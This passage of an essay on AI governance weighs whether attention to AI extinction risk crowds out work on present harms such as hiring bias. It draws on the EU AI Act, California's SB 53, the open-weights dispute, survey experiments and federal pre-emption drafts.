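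There are also practical reasons to keep the subjects apart. The California State Assembly's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, described tools that make predictions about people as relatively simple and said they fail in very different ways from frontier models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) found that many regulations rest on assumptions about predictive systems that do not hold for models that generate text and images. These are good reasons to use different tests, but weaker reasons to leave bias out of the tests on frontier models, now that employers can use those same general-purpose models to screen résumés.

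The EU's AI Act is better evidence for shared rules, because it covers all three cases in one law. Hiring is on its list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the definition of a "serious incident" includes one person's death and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. The employer's screening tool and the model that could help with a weapon are therefore mostly subject to different requirements, even though one law covers both.

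The protection for job applicants has also been delayed. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but according to SAIG, a May 2026 agreement to amend the Act postponed it. The annotated text of *Article 14* now gives December 2, 2027, as the date for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The article does not yet bind anyone, more than three years after the Center endorsed human oversight as a rule that would help with both kinds of harm.

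### Rules that spare current products

Myers West had predicted in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models would not cover present products. In an interview that the AI Now Institute republished, she said that OpenAI always limited its calls for regulation to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". She argued that companies know regulation is coming and support the kinds that might prevent bolder rules. In another interview on the AI Now Institute's site, she was equally suspicious of licenses like those Bengio proposed. She expected companies to obtain the license and carry on as before, without facing real liability when their systems went wrong.

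The state laws have borne out about half of this. Their thresholds cover some models already on the market. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and made this compulsory for those companies' frontier models. But because of how these laws define harm, they require a developer to assess whether its chatbot could help make a nerve agent, and not whether it treats women fairly or endangers teenagers.

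The laws do little to block stronger rules directly. SB 53 stops cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but they can still act on discrimination. A company's support for a rule also doesn't make the rule useless. Testing a model for weapons risks can save lives even if the company running the test would rather discuss weapons than bias. But Myers West's objection shows that a law can include much of what the safety side wants while doing almost nothing for people with complaints about present harms.

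### The conflict over open weights

Some rules meant to prevent catastrophe could make present harms worse. The sharpest dispute is over *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own computers. A developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

Bengio therefore asked the senators to let only licensed people and organizations access the code and weights of models above a critical level of ability. This makes sense for the model that helps with a weapon, but researchers also need weights to study and repair bias. The method that Karvonen and Marks used to neutralize race and gender inside a model requires access to its internal activations, which outsiders usually have only when the weights are open. Restrictions would also give more power to the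 few companies that hold licenses, and Bengio counts the concentration of power as a present harm.

He saw this problem and proposed that a substantial share of the licensed organizations should have to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. This partly answers the worry about who profits from powerful models and who controls them. It does less for independent researchers who want to examine a model but have no license. They could still study weaker models, because the restriction would begin only above a certain level of ability, but employers may well be using the stronger ones.

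*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) describes the same tension in general terms: spreading control of AI more widely can make laws harder to enforce, and limiting a model's dangerous abilities can also weaken its useful ones. The dispute is also not simply between safety and ethics. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) observed that AI Now's brief made no separate provision for open-source AI, and asked for meaningful requirements over the whole life of any general-purpose model.

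California's legislators did not adopt Bengio's licenses. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. The law's security provisions cover only unreleased weights.

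## Whether attention to extinction risk takes attention from present harms

Two fields that draw on the same pool of attention may compete for it or help each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, used this model to explain why nobody can settle by reasoning alone the objection that extinction risk distracts from present harms. If the pool is fixed, every article, grant or hearing devoted to extinction risk leaves one fewer for present harms. But warnings of extinction may also attract people who had never thought about AI, and some of them may start to worry about bias or surveillance. If enough do, present harms gain more attention than they lose.

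Häggström gave no numbers, so let P₀ and P₁ be the size of the pool before and after the warnings, and let s₀ and s₁ be the shares that go to present harms. Present harms receive more after the warnings if s₁P₁ > s₀P₀, or equivalently if P₁/P₀ > s₀/s₁.

Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, and 80 of them are about present harms. After warnings about extinction risk, that share falls to 50 percent. Coverage of present harms then grows only if the monthly total rises above 160 articles. A total of 200 would include 100 articles about present harms, but a total of 140 would include only 70.

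This compares coverage before and after the warnings, but the dispute is about what the warnings caused. ChatGPT came out a few months earlier and would have drawn reporters to AI anyway. If coverage would have grown to 150 articles without any talk of extinction, and present harms had kept an 80 percent share, they would have had 120 articles. With only half the coverage, they would need a total of 240 articles to match that. So coverage of present harms could rise after the warnings and still be lower than it would have been without them.

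### What warnings do to readers

The largest direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

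The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection is right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

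| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
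| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results is in the direction the objection predicts. It narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

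The experiments also don't test much of what the critics fear. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public heard warnings for months. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, but an editor has to choose which ones go on the front page.

A much smaller experiment, Friedrich's 2023 survey of 82 students for a four-week course project, had found a benefit. Friedrich asked some students about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those who had just thought about safety were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it. Starting with bias did not significantly raise support for safety. A sample that small is a reason to run a larger study, and Hoes and Gilardi's found a clear increase in concern about immediate harms only in its first experiment.

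In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of four messages about AI. Each person did this 15 times, with sets drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers belong to groups that want the public to demand action on AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so the result was unwelcome for their side.

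The test measured persuasion, not whether a message about extinction makes the next message about jobs less effective. But its results make one version of the distraction objection less plausible. If messages about extinction are so unpersuasive, they are unlikely to be drawing many voters away from campaigns about work or children. The results also weaken Bengio's claim that alarm about extinction helps those campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that present harms are the better way to build support for rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe. The two kinds of work would then still be complementary, but attention to present harms would help efforts to prevent catastrophe, the reverse of what Bengio described.

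Extinction risk does not seem to dominate researchers' attention either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that most of the nearly 4,000 AI researchers surveyed were not preoccupied with apocalyptic outcomes.

Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written one of the most specific attacks on the pause letter, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that the paper tested the objection only as it applies to individual opinion, not to the coalitions that influence policy, but he thought events had not supported that second version either. In his view, the ethics and safety camps had repeatedly benefited from each other since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

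### Press coverage, searches and grants

Häggström relied on Grunewald (2023), who collected indicators of attention and funding from before and after the spring 2023 warnings. Google searches for AI ethics and for algorithmic bias rose. Prominent critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

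These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics, but they do not show that the warnings helped, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI in the same months. Grunewald tried to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT by adjusting for searches about AI in general. Most of the remaining effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly fewer for copyright, but other events could have caused both changes. The grants are even harder to interpret, since a foundation may take months to approve a grant and could have chosen the recipient before the warnings.

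Häggström wrote that neither Grunewald's work nor Friedrich's was conclusive, but that critics were still premature in being so certain that safety coverage hurts AI ethics. He took a firmer position in the abstract of the essay's later version, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), where he attributed the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings.

Later search data do not fit either side's account well. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letters and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If searches are a fair guide, a present harm raised public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings about extinction did.

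Spillover may also be weak among researchers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the two kinds of research as largely parallel tracks. A researcher who comes to AI out of concern about deceptive models may therefore never work on biased ones, even though the field has grown.

### Governments and their agendas

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, noted that findings about individuals do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A fixed pool of attention is also most realistic in institutions, because a summit has a set number of sessions and a legislature sits for a set number of weeks.

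Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that governments had already neglected present harms in this way. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of AI and sorted those harms and risks into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. Governments had this evidence, they wrote, yet speculative catastrophes dominated the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's talks on AI. They called this difference between the evidence and the discussions a "visibility gap."

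The summit's program supports them. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers had said beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defends the choice on similar grounds, comparing it to climate summits that put global warming ahead of habitat loss. This is a good reason for one summit to concentrate on catastrophe, but it helps job applicants who face bias only if the other bodies deal with that bias.

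Swoboda and colleagues also examined the distraction objection. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI, and together these effects distract from present harms. They doubted that the talk causes any of these effects. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing down risks.

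They judged the objection "largely unsupported," while accepting that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Their case against crowding out relies heavily on Grunewald's indicators, so it has the same uncertainty about causes. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their analysis shows that the critics have not proved that distraction happens, but it does not rule it out.

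Bengio made the opposite claim, that the alarm of 2023 was speeding up action on present harms. His best evidence came after he wrote, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Officials had clearly not dropped present harms, but the order came almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so the alarm cannot have been the only cause. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

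California's record offers some support for both sides. Swoboda and colleagues recounted that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialized models. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, and vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. A critic could argue that catastrophic risk crowded out a present harm. But that October Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots, which addresses a present harm, and the stated reason for vetoing SB 7 was that it was too broad.

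Colorado has the law most directly aimed at biased hiring. In 2024 its legislators passed an act against discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but they postponed it before it took effect. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that by October 2026 the state had become the test case in a court fight over who may regulate AI. Businesses had complained about the cost of complying, and they would have done so even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. Laws on present harms are weak, but their main opponents have been companies and the White House.

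Common opposition has put people who work on catastrophic AI risk and people who work on present harms on the same side. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried several times to override, or *pre-empt*, state AI laws with federal law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after state officials from both parties, children's advocates and AI safety groups objected.

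On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more tempting offer in a 269-page draft that combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also opposed it for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

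This is close to the bargain the critics had feared, in which the safety side gets its audits and the states lose the power to protect workers and consumers. The safety group did not accept it, but its published complaint was that the audits and other rules were too weak, so a draft with stronger ones might divide the opposition. The effect on the states is also less simple. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the freeze as covering laws on AI *development*. On a narrow reading, that would restrict laws like SB 53 more than a law on how employers use a finished hiring tool.

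Groups concerned with present harms protect catastrophic-risk laws when they defend states' power to regulate AI, whether or not they care about extinction. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. EPIC holds that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, a position that covers both New York's rules on frontier models and Colorado's on discrimination. This is good evidence that the two causes can share political support for defending state laws, but the camps have not had to agree on what a federal law should contain.

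Bengio's later work is a better example for the critics. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the science for governments. The first edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on weapons and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks. It kept sections on fake content, cyberattacks and the labor market and added one on human autonomy, but it had none on bias or privacy. The editors had limited space and cut sections on some of the harms that AI ethics researchers care about most, though governments can get evidence on discrimination elsewhere.

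### Which problem comes first

People can rank one problem above another without causing anyone to neglect the second. Geoffrey Hinton has called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination," and added in the same sentence that bias needs urgent attention now. Häggström complained that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had quoted Hinton without that second half, which shows that he was not calling for bias to be ignored. A critic may still object to the ranking, since an official who accepts it would have a reason to cut work on bias first when money runs short.

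Bengio defended a similar view in answer 17 of his list. He agreed that uncertain risks should count for less and gave this as one reason to care about present harms. But he insisted that the size of the harm should count too. He also distinguished unlikely events from events whose details are uncertain, and he thought the right response to the second kind is to find out more.

He also offered a way to put numbers on the disagreement. Let A be the probability that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, B is the probability that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, C that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defenses hold. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

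A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D).

Someone who puts all four at 50 percent gets a risk of about 19 percent. A skeptic who puts the first three at 10 percent and gives the defenses a 90 percent chance of working gets about 0.2 percent, roughly a hundredth as much. Both sets of numbers are invented, but someone could sincerely hold either.

Even the skeptic's figure of 0.2 percent does not clearly make present harms the higher priority, since a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would amount to about 15 million expected deaths. To rank discrimination higher, the skeptic has to argue that such estimates are too arbitrary to guide policy, that spending would hardly reduce the risk, or that justice for people already suffering does not depend on this kind of calculation. Critics have made the last kind of argument on behalf of poorer countries in particular. *How could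 the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warned that wealthy parties in the global North may reduce future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering.

The essay in Noema accepted that the problems overlap but ranked them in the opposite order from Hinton. It argued that researchers could lower existential risk by working on tangible harms, without making extinction a global priority. Someone on the safety side can accept the same overlap and conclude that work on extinction should come first because it will also help with bias, so the overlap alone does not establish which view is right.

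Work on extinction risk and work on present harms can compete for the same people's time. Suppose a regulator has money for ten auditors. All ten could learn to check both hiring tools and frontier models, but each can check only one at a time. The regulator might think extinction is the graver threat and still send eight of them to employers, because they know how to find bias and nobody yet has a reliable test for loss of control. Or it might send eight to frontier developers, because that work is newer and each additional auditor could discover more. To choose, it has to estimate how much harm the next audit would prevent in each place.
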